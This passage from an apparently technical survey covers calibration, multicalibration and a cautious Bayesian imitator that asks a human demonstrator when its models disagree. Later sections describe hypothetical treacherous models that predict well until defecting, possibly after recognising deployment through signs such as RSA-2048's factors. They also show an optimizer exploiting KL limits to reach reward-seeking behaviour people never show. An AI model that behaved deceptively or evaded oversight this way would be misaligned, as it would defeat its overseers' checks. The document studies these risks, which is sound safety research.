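Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that networks which learn quickly from fresh data also generalize well from repeated data. In one test they compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that could represent all the same functions. When trained repeatedly on the same 50,000 images, both networks fitted them almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did better on new images. It also learned faster when trained on fresh images. One could therefore explain its advantage by its faster online learning, without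 asking which of the many perfect fits SGD tends to find.

The match does not extend to log loss, which the regret bounds and the prequential code use. The networks trained on repeated images became overconfident, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Soudry and colleagues, so their log loss on new images ended up far from that of the copies trained on fresh data. The gap in soft error was larger for small samples and for training without augmentation, and it can be large even in linear regression. The experiments covered only image classification.

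### Repeated text, chosen order and rewards

When a language model sees a text for the second time, its loss on that text partly measures memory. Prequential coding still works if it counts only the loss on the first encounter with each text. Blier and Ollivier note that the learner may train on all earlier examples in any way between predictions. Web text also contains many duplicate documents. Alice can send later copies in few bits because Bob has already seen the first, but this is weak evidence that the model predicts new documents well.

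Developers may also choose the order of the text. Regret and message length are meaningful for any order, but online-to-batch conversion requires independent draws from one distribution. If a developer saves the cleanest text for the end, the loss can fall simply because that text is easier to predict. The final value of the loss curve then does not estimate the final model's loss on the whole data set.

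Finzi and colleagues had this problem when they trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 125 billion tokens, using a method that draws more text from sources on which the loss is falling fastest. To calculate the area, they had to measure the final model's loss on all the training data instead of using the last value of the loss curve.

Reinforcement learning, which often follows this first stage of training, changes the problem more fundamentally because the model writes its own answers and learns from rewards. There is no fixed text for Alice to send, and no fixed sequence on which to compare two predictors, because a model with other weights would have written other answers and received other rewards. Reinforcement learning also changes how the model predicts ordinary text. A safety argument that relies on low regret during the first stage would therefore need further evidence about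 the model that users get.

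## Calibration tests: what a low loss guarantees without a true model

Nobody knows how far a large language model's loss is from the lowest its weights could achieve, but we can use fresh data to check whether its probabilities are calibrated. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage she uses.

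A forecaster can be calibrated without a true model or the best one available. One who gives the long-run average every day is calibrated, though her forecasts are of little use. In the first section's example, the 0.8 coin is the best predictor in its class but not calibrated, because the event it gives an 80% chance happens only half the time.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a model puts every patient's chance of returning to hospital at either 20% or 60%. Each row of the table covers a quarter of the patients.

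| Forecast | Age group | Share who return | Share minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 65 | 10% | −0.1 |
| 20% | 65 and over | 30% | +0.1 |
| 60% | Under 65 | 70% | +0.1 |
| 60% | 65 and over | 50% | −0.1 |

The model is calibrated, because 20% of all patients with the lower forecast return, and 60% of those with the higher one. It is also right on average within each age group, where the mean forecast and the share who return are both 40%. But the forecast in every row is off by ten percentage points.

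Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to rule out such errors. Let y be 1 if the patient returns and 0 otherwise, and let f(x) be the forecast for a patient with data x. A test c is any function of x and f(x) with values between −1 and 1, and its violation is

β = E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]

The predictor f is multicalibrated to within γ for a class of tests if no test in the class has a violation larger than γ in size. Tests that depend only on f(x) check ordinary calibration. Tests that depend only on x check multiaccuracy, which is weaker than multicalibration. The hospital model is multiaccurate for the two age groups, but a test that equals +1 in the two rows where the forecast is too low and −1 in the other two has a violation of 0.1.

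In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021), Dwork and colleagues describe the same idea as a game. Replace each real outcome with a simulated one, which is 1 with probability f(x). The predictor passes if no test in a given class can tell real outcomes from simulated ones. There are four levels, depending on what the test can use besides the input and the outcome:

1. nothing else, which corresponds to multiaccuracy;
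2. the forecast for that input, which corresponds to multicalibration;
3. the model's forecasts for any inputs;
4. the model's full code.

Let T₁ be 1 if the test accepts the outcome y = 1 as real and 0 otherwise, and define T₀ in the same way for y = 0. The verdict is T₀ + y·(T₁ − T₀). Simulated outcomes have mean f(x), so the test accepts real outcomes more often than simulated ones by E[(T₁ − T₀)(y − f(x))], which is the multicalibration violation of the test c = T₁ − T₀. In the hospital example, a test could accept "returned" in the two rows where the forecast is too low and "did not return" in the two where it is too high. It would accept 60% of real outcomes and 50% of simulated ones.

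### Why a violation means the loss could be lower

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, start from a lemma that earlier researchers had used to build multicalibrated predictors. If a test c has violation β, add βc to the forecast. Writing L for the expected squared loss, we get

L(f + βc) = L(f) − 2β · E[c · (y − f)] + β² · E[c²] ≤ L(f) − β²

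because the first expectation is β and c² is at most 1. If the new forecast falls below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the nearest limit only brings it closer to the outcome.

A violation of 0.1 therefore means a simple correction lowers the loss by at least 0.01. In the hospital example, the correction changes the four forecasts to 10%, 30%, 70% and 50%, and the loss falls by exactly 0.01. If no such correction can lower a predictor's loss by more than 0.0004, all its violations are at most 0.02. The proof makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from, and the predictor may still be far from the truth.

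But if the corrected predictor is outside the original class, the best predictor in the class can be badly miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression on a single input. Half the examples have label 0 and inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half have label 1 and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, ½ between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The logistic curve with the lowest log loss is approximately 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)). When it predicts 75%, label 1 occurs half the time, and when it predicts 90%, label 1 always occurs. The constant forecast of 50% is also in the class and is perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss.

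### Large networks can contain their own corrections

Neural networks are more flexible in this respect. If f is a network with n neurons and the test c is a network with k neurons, a network with n + k + 2 neurons can compute the corrected forecast. The two extra neurons keep the forecast between 0 and 1.

Let OPT(n) be the lowest squared loss of any network with n neurons. Suppose a network f with n neurons has a loss within ε of OPT(n) and a violation β. The correction gives a network with k + 2 more neurons and a loss lower by at least β², so β² is at most ε plus the difference between OPT(n) and OPT(n + k + 2). OPT never rises as n grows and always lies between 0 and 1, so if n increases in steps of k + 2, OPT can fall by more than α in at most 1/α steps. There are k + 2 such sequences of sizes, so the difference exceeds α for at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

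Except at sizes where a few more neurons would lower the loss a lot, the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues guarantees that a network within ε of the lowest loss for its size has no violation above √(α + ε) on any test that a k-neuron network can compute. With k = 100, α = 0.0003 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.02 and there are at most 340,000 exceptional sizes. A size picked at random from the first ten million would have at most a 3.4% chance of being exceptional. A small penalty on the number of neurons removes the exceptions, because the minimum of the penalized loss can't be at such a size.

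The theorem requires f to be almost as good as the best network of its size, though no network has to be the true model. Nobody has proved that SGD achieves this, and on hard parity problems it does not. Błasiok and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover SGD. They also warn against concluding that minimizing the loss automatically produces fairness.

### A weaker condition, for calibration alone

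In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok and colleagues replace near-optimality with a condition that a network can meet even if much better networks exist. They allow only corrections that depend on the forecast itself, changing v to v + η(v), where η may vary no faster than v. The most that such a correction can lower the squared loss is the post-processing gap. The largest violation among tests of this smooth kind is the smooth calibration error, and they prove that

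(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 · (smooth calibration error)

So a small gap is necessary and sufficient for good calibration. A similar result holds for log loss if the correction applies to the logit, the number the network converts into a probability. If no such correction lowers the loss by more than 0.0008 nats per example, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. But the result does not guarantee calibration within groups, and the hospital model would pass this test.

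Błasiok and colleagues give several reasons to expect trained networks to meet this condition, and describe the ones about SGD as informal. Adding a layer or two to a deep network is enough to compute a simple correction, so engineers who could gain from one would probably have found it by training a deeper network. SGD might also find the correction by itself. Finally, if SGD's implicit bias means that it in effect minimizes the squared loss plus λ times some measure of complexity, and a simple correction raises the complexity by at most 1, then no such correction can lower the loss by more than λ. The smooth calibration error is then at most √λ.

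The condition applies to the loss on new data, which is why some networks fail it. Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network became overconfident with long training, so shrinking its logits would have lowered its log loss on held-out images. When a language model sees each text only once, its training loss is also its loss on new text, so any correction that would lower one would lower the other.

### Testing networks on groups of people

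In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training gives good calibration within groups. They used nine data sets and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, for example by age, race or the topic of a text. They compared ordinary training with two algorithms that search for calibration errors within groups and correct them, and with isotonic regression. Isotonic regression ignores groups and replaces each forecast with a corrected one that never falls as the original forecast rises.

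The table shows the worst group's calibration error, which is roughly the average difference between forecast and frequency. MEPS is a survey of medical spending, Civil Comments contains online comments, and Amazon Polarity contains product reviews. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats all inputs as independent. DistilBERT is a small pretrained language model, and ResNet-56 is a 56-layer network.

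| Data and model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Better multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS, small network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.076 |
| MEPS, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Civil Comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Amazon Polarity, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

The special algorithms usually did not significantly improve small networks on tables of personal data, though on one set of mortgage data they lowered the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07. On images and text, the better of these algorithms improved five of the six networks, sometimes by more than half. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) likewise finds that some ordinary predictors already have low multicalibration error, but that in general they need correction.

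The last two rows of the table show different problems. With DistilBERT, a correction that ignores groups nearly halved the worst-group error, so much of the problem was ordinary miscalibration. With the ResNet, isotonic regression lowered the overall calibration error from 0.039 to 0.007 but the worst-group error only to 0.078. The ResNet's errors cancelled out between groups, as in the hospital example.

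The test in these experiments is much easier than the theorem's, because a predictor can do well on 20 named groups and fail on many others that a small network could pick out.

### Language models before and after fine-tuning

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so the probabilities of individual tokens don't directly show how confident it is in an answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence and checked how often that answer was right. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, data set and answer style, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

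Nearly all base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even small models that got many answers wrong. Many models trained further for conversation were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that also learned from comparisons between answers.

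The difference in training objective could explain this. Suppose one answer to a question is right with probability 60% and another with probability 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model assigns them those probabilities. But if a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a model that gives the first answer with probability p earns 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1, where the model always gives the first answer and is right 60% of the time.

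Reasoning step by step also harmed calibration on mathematics, making even base models underconfident. For example, if 70% of the sampled solutions reach the right number and the others reach various wrong ones, the most common answer is right but the measured confidence is only 70%.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain both the successes and this failure by how easy the necessary corrections are to learn. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first word, so it must already be able to predict roughly how often it will end up answering "Paris". It can do this for simple questions, but usually not for a long calculation. They tested the idea on five base models by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. Where the add-on did badly, calibration was generally poor. They prove that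 a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of the corresponding type would improve it, but they assume that pretraining finds all the easy corrections.

The evidence on fine-tuning with example answers is mixed. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that instruction tuning made several open models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, whichever instruction data the developers used. One possible reason is that fine-tuning lowers the log loss on the instruction data, which need not resemble exam questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also concludes that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration, even when accuracy improves. It adds that most benchmarks score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which rewards guessing.

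Good calibration does not make a model truthful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that calibrated base models must make some errors. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a badly calibrated model of text.

### One predictor for many losses

Multicalibration also gives a best-in-class guarantee. Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2022 that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor, meaning that users with different loss functions can each use its forecasts to do nearly as well, by their own loss, as the best predictor in a comparison class.

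The argument is short if the class of tests is rich enough. Take any loss between 0 and 1, and suppose the user chooses the action with the lowest expected loss according to f(x). On simulated outcomes, no comparison rule h can do better, because f(x) is the true probability there. Switching from simulated to real outcomes changes the expected loss of h by the violation of the test

c = ℓ(1, h(x)) − ℓ(0, h(x))

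where ℓ(y, a) is the loss of action a when the outcome is y. It changes the expected loss of the user's own rule by the violation of a similar test that depends only on f(x). If both violations are at most γ, the user's loss on real outcomes exceeds that of h by at most 2γ. With γ = 0.02, this is within 0.04 of the best comparison rule for every such loss, and without retraining.

In the earlier four-input example, the linear classifier with the lowest log loss was wrong 90% of the time. The most accurate linear classifier predicts + for positive inputs and is wrong 10% of the time. The lowest-loss classifier has a violation of 0.41 on the test that equals +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. After one correction, it gives + a probability of 90% at x = 1 and 86% at x = 10. Predicting the more probable label is then wrong 10% of the time, the same as the most accurate linear classifier.

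The comparison class can be no richer than the tests. In the network theorem, the tests are networks with k neurons, while the predictor needs many more. The result therefore does not show that the large network is close to the best network of its own size on every loss.

### Which errors the tests miss

Someone has to choose the tests, because demanding good calibration on every group would amount to demanding a perfect predictor. Hansen and colleagues point out that nearly any imperfect predictor fails on some group, such as the set of all inputs that it gets wrong. The tests also cannot protect a group that nobody can identify from the inputs.

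The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up a share q of the population, the lemma's argument with a larger correction shows that the average error within the group is at most √(δ/q), where δ is the most that any correction could lower the loss. If δ is 0.0004, the bound is about 0.06 for a tenth of the population, 0.2 for one person in a hundred, and 1 for one person in 2,500, which guarantees nothing.

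All the guarantees apply only to the distribution on which the loss is low. A model can be calibrated on its training text as a whole but not on the trivia questions within it, unless the class of tests includes one that picks out trivia questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their explanation to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the questions are too unlike the training data.

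Finding violations can also take a lot of data and computation. According to Hansen and colleagues, the standard guarantee for the original algorithm requires a number of examples proportional to 1/α⁴, where α is the permitted violation, so halving α requires 16 times as many. These examples usually have to come out of the training set. On the mortgage data, holding back enough of them to minimize the worst-group error lowered accuracy by about 2%. Searching a whole class of tests also requires at least a weak agnostic learner for that class, and for some classes no efficient one is known.

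The violation is also an average over all inputs. If an input comes up once in a million cases, even a completely wrong forecast on it changes any violation by at most one millionth. A model could therefore pass a test with a limit of 0.02 and still fail every time on the rare inputs where an error would do the most harm.

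## Imitation with a Bayesian guarantee, and whether a trained network inherits it

Some Bayesian learners come with a guarantee about rare events. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It learns to imitate a demonstrator, such as a human expert, by observing the demonstrator's choices. Its environment never resets, so a serious mistake may be permanent. When its models of the demonstrator give different predictions, it has the demonstrator choose.

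### Acting only as far as the leading models agree

At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. Update a posterior over models of the demonstrator, using only the choices that the demonstrator made.
2. Rank the models by posterior weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it.
3. Take each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
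4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator keeps two models. One gives a 90% probability that the demonstrator goes left, and the other gives 60%. The imitator then goes left with probability 60%, goes right with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%.

Cohen and colleagues tested this in a simulated travel agency, where the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three clients who quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The class had 531,441 models, including the true one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Roughly 12,300 steps in each run required a choice, so it asked for help on about 4% of them.

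The guarantee assumes that the class contains the true model of the demonstrator, with prior weight w. The imitator drops this model only if the model's posterior weight falls below α, which means the inverse of that weight exceeds 1/α. The inverse starts at 1/w and never rises in expectation, so the chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α/w.

As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. An action the demonstrator rarely takes can become slightly more likely, because the demonstrator may also choose it when asked. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's own probability of taking it. These factors multiply over time. If the query probabilities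 in a run add up to 5, a rare event can become at most e⁵, or about 148, times as likely.

The guarantee on rare events is therefore only as good as the limit on queries. For A possible actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A · (24/w + 12)/α³

Queries must become rarer, because otherwise this sum would be infinite. But α has to be smaller than w, so the limit on the sum grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks. With two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.1%, the limit is 4.8 trillion, so the imitator could ask at every step for 4.8 trillion steps without exceeding it. Over 1,000 steps, the corresponding bound on the probability of a bad event is informative only if the demonstrator's probability of causing it is below about e^(−1,700,000). For the travel agency, the limit on the sum is about 10⁵⁰, but the imitator asked only 487 times. Cohen and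 colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

### When the demonstrator is not in the class

A prior weight w of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is harmless for an ordinary Bayesian average, because its regret is then at most 100 ln 2, or about 69 nats, over any number of steps. But for the cautious imitator, the same weight makes 1/w⁴ about 10¹²⁰.

Now suppose that no model is true and the best one loses 0.001 nats per step more than the demonstrator's own probabilities would. After a million steps, that adds 1,000 nats, for a total of at most 1,069. Even this small average loss can allow disastrous actions. Suppose the demonstrator never presses a button that would cause a disaster, but every model in the class gives pressing it a probability of 0.1% at each step. The extra loss is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats per step. Because the models all agree on the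 0.1%, the imitator doesn't ask the demonstrator what to do, and it presses the button about 1,000 times in a million steps.

The imitator can also settle on the worse of two models when neither is true, as the two coins from the first section show. If a demonstrator chooses "heads" or "tails" by flipping a fair coin, and the models give heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the imitator begins by querying the demonstrator 70% of the time. Once one model's weight falls below α, the imitator drops that model and stops querying, so it learns nothing more. With α = 0.001, it ends up with the worse model in about one run in five. If the demonstrator instead chose heads 80% of the time, the chance of dropping the 0.8 model would be at most 0.2%.

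Cohen and colleagues say that assuming a true model is often unrealistic. They suggest that if the best available model rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will plausibly cause it rarely too. The coins are a counterexample for any fixed α, though a smaller α helps. When α is one in a million, the imitator keeps the wrong coin in about 7% of runs.

### The forum exchange

Cohen announced the result on an online forum for alignment research under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that training selects models that predict well, and a model with goals of its own may also do so. Such a treacherous model could predict accurately until a false prediction served its goals. The imitator's defence is that the true model, if it has been kept, would give a different prediction at that moment.

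Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned how many queries the imitator needs. In a simplified version of his example, a million models have equal prior weight, and each wrong model makes an error at a different step. An ordinary Bayesian average loses at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, in total. But the imitator needs almost a million queries, because each answer eliminates only one model.

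Cohen replied that early answers would usually eliminate a large share of the models at once. After that, the number of queries would depend on the weight of treacherous models relative to the true one. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm for the simplest case, with two actions and models that predict with certainty. If treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true model has at least δ, the algorithm needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries.

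Christiano accepted this for demonstrators who never act at random, but thought that ε/δ could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because if models are a trillion bits long, a treacherous one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the honest one. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines if it computes the subroutine instead of storing it. Nobody in the discussion had a proof either way.

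Evan Hubinger questioned whether the guarantee carries over to SGD. He first objected that Cohen had assumed the trained model was a perfect Bayesian, but withdrew this when he realized that the Bayesian updating represented the training process. He still objected that practical training is a local search, which takes much less compute than updating a whole population of models and returns only one. If the search finds a deceptive model first, it doesn't help that the class also contains a correct one.

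The parity experiments support Hubinger's premise, because in them SGD misses a perfect predictor that the network can represent. But that failure is easy to see in the training loss, while his worry requires a model that fits the training data as well as the correct one and behaves differently later. Having only one network is a problem in any case, since we can't tell from one network where the leading models disagree.

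Kosoy replied that there is no sharp divide between SGD and Bayesian learning. She argued that any effective learner must have a good bound on the number of examples it needs, relative to some rich prior. Random starting weights might then produce several leading models. Hubinger doubted this because networks from the same training process tend to be highly correlated, as the experiments with ensembles confirm.

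Kosoy's general claim is plausible, but it provides too weak a guarantee for the imitator. A bound on the number of examples usually limits only average error, which a treacherous model can keep very low by erring rarely. Kosoy said that one would still have to modify the algorithm in question to use confidence thresholds and prove a bound for it.

She also proposed training a network on simulated worlds drawn from a prior, with a reward for good predictions, a penalty for bad ones, and no reward or penalty for asking. If a model fails at random, testing it for n simulated lifetimes can reduce the chance of failure in one real lifetime to about 1/n. Hubinger answered that a model could instead fail only after it sees a sign that training cannot fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Kosoy replied that no such sign exists if the real world is also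 a draw from the training prior. Hubinger thought that competitive systems would have to learn from real data, which would let them recognize deployment.

For Kosoy, this meant that the weak point was realizability, not the difference between SGD and Bayes. Hubinger agreed under her definition, which requires the real world to look like a draw from the prior, but he doubted that the assumption was practical. The button example supports Kosoy, because exact Bayesian updating fails there too. But realizability alone would not make an imitator trained by SGD safe, because the true model could be in the class and training might still never produce it.

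In this exchange, Cohen argued that his method avoids treacherous models through error bounds, and that neural networks lack such bounds. He suggested gated linear networks, which learn without backpropagation and have these bounds, as a safer component. His claim about neural networks is too strong, since PAC-Bayes bounds apply to them. But those bounds cover only average error on the training distribution, and the imitator needs a limit on each action's probability in situations that may be entirely new.

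### An optimizer can exploit a Bayesian imitator

Language model developers often train a model to imitate people and then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward. To stop the second stage from producing strange behaviour, they limit the KL divergence of the new policy from the imitator. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit can be weak even if the imitator is an exact Bayesian.

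KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so a policy can stay within a KL limit of an accurate imitator and still do things that people never do. Suppose people never press a button and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the people from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. A policy that always presses the button has a divergence from the imitator of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which may be within the limit even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

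More data does not solve this. Cohen and colleagues consider a Bayesian whose class contains all computable models, with shorter programs getting more prior weight. For every model of the demonstrator, the class contains a variant that behaves identically until some easily described event that has never happened, such as the first message in Welsh, and then maximizes the reward. If this change adds 20 bits to the program, the variant has about a millionth of the original's prior weight. Data from before the event cannot reduce that ratio, because both models make the same predictions until then.

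When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of roughly one in a million. Someone who only samples from the imitator will almost never see it. An optimizer can switch to it by adding 20 bits, or about 14 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator, and can then continue without adding more. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

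They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a copy of Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarding it when the student, played by the original Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. The training limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used most of its permitted divergence on the first few silences, after which the original model was also likely to continue with silence. With 10 nats, the teacher did much the same, but less reliably.

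In paired comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. When conversations were longer but the total divergence allowed was the same, empty replies were at least as frequent as in shorter ones, so a low divergence per token is not reassuring.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether maximizing a reward is simple enough to have this effect. Mixtral also isn't a Bayesian learner. The experiment had only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which they discarded because the teacher had learned too little.

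Their fix is to measure the optimizer's divergence from the cautious imitator of 2021 instead. If that imitator has kept the true model, it gives every action at most the probability the demonstrator does, so divergence from the imitator is at least as large as divergence from the demonstrator. In the button example, the true model gives pressing the button zero probability, so the cautious imitator does too, and no finite limit on divergence allows the optimizer to press it. The optimizer must sometimes ask for help, because the limit may rule out every action.

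Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute this imitator for a language model. An ensemble might approximate the set of kept models, but they are reluctant to endorse using one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant regions of the posterior.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have worked on two related proposals. The first is a Bayesian oracle that would check another system's actions. It would search for theories that are plausible given the data and reject an action if any of them predicted too high a chance of harm. Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they put the chance of harm at 0.1%, 0.2% and 30%. The weighted average is only about 0.4%, but a cautious oracle would use the 30%. The second proposal, Scientist AI, is a design for a system that explains observations and answers questions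 with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world.

Both depend critically on the quality of the approximate posterior, which the recent comparisons between SGD and the posterior don't measure. The 2026 counts of binary networks by Pakman and colleagues compare average accuracy, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker's 2025 experiment covers only solutions that SGD had already found. A training method could do well on both tests and still miss the one theory that predicts harm.

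### Bounds for changing data and incomplete hypotheses

The imitator's guarantee doesn't require new situations to resemble old ones. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a bound with the same advantage for Bayesian learning on neural networks. Take any weights w*, and let V be the share of the prior volume in which the network's log probabilities match those at w* to within ε bits on every possible input. For N examples with yes-or-no labels, the Bayesian average satisfies, in expectation,

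total loss ≤ total loss of w* + log₂(1/V) + Nε

The proof is the two-line argument from the first section, with a region of weights in place of a single hypothesis. The bound holds for any inputs, and w* need not be the true process. If log₂(1/V) is 1,000 bits and ε is 0.001, the average's total loss over a million examples is at most 2,000 bits more than that of w*.

Singular learning theory measures a similar volume, but the match only has to be good on average over the training distribution. Requiring a match on every input can make V much smaller. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate V for real networks.

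The bound also limits only the total loss, not when the losses occur. Suppose a classifier sees only outdoor photographs of animals and then only indoor ones. Even if w* makes almost no errors on either, an allowance of 1,000 bits permits nearly 1,000 mistakes in a row on the first indoor photographs. The Bayesian recovers because it keeps updating on the correct labels, which a network with fixed weights cannot do. Bushnaq's proof uses exact Bayesian updating and does not cover SGD.

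Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped develop, does not require any hypothesis to describe the whole world. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the learner chooses the action whose worst expected result within the set is best. One hypothesis about a coin might be that the chance of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.6. This is true of a fair coin and of one whose bias drifts within that range for unknown reasons. A learner that relies on this hypothesis would pay up to 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads.

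For imitation, a hypothesis could specify only that the demonstrator never presses the button, so it could be true even when every complete model of the demonstrator is false. But vague hypotheses give weak guarantees. For example, "the chance of heads is between 0 and 1" is always true but useless for betting. In the forum discussion, Christiano was fairly uncertain whether the approach would work. Kosoy had several ideas for an efficient algorithm that considers many hypotheses, but said she was nowhere near a solution.

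### What a transfer proof would need

To show that trained networks inherit the imitator's guarantee, a proof would need at least the following assumptions:

1. **A good enough model in the class.** Some setting of the weights must give each dangerous action a probability no higher than the demonstrator does, or at least a tolerably low one. Low average loss does not ensure this.
2. **A training method that finds such a model.** Safety does not require the whole posterior, because one good model among those kept is enough to veto an action. If each of five networks independently had a 10% chance of missing a danger, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they always failed together, it would be once in ten.
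3. **A rule for keeping models that works without exact posterior weights.** The imitator needs a lower limit on the good model's prior weight to set α. SGD does not provide posterior weights, and two training runs that end at different networks do not show how much weight each deserves.
4. **A manageable number of queries.** Refusing every action is perfectly safe, so the proof must also show that the kept models come to agree. The present bound is far too loose for this.
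5. **A demonstrator who keeps answering.** Asking must be possible before each risky action, and the network must learn from the answers without losing the good model. Ordinary deployment with fixed weights meets neither condition.
6. **A world that treats both alike.** The bound on rare events assumes that an action has the same consequences whether the imitator or the demonstrator takes it. An attacker who can tell them apart, and responds differently to the imitator, violates this assumption.
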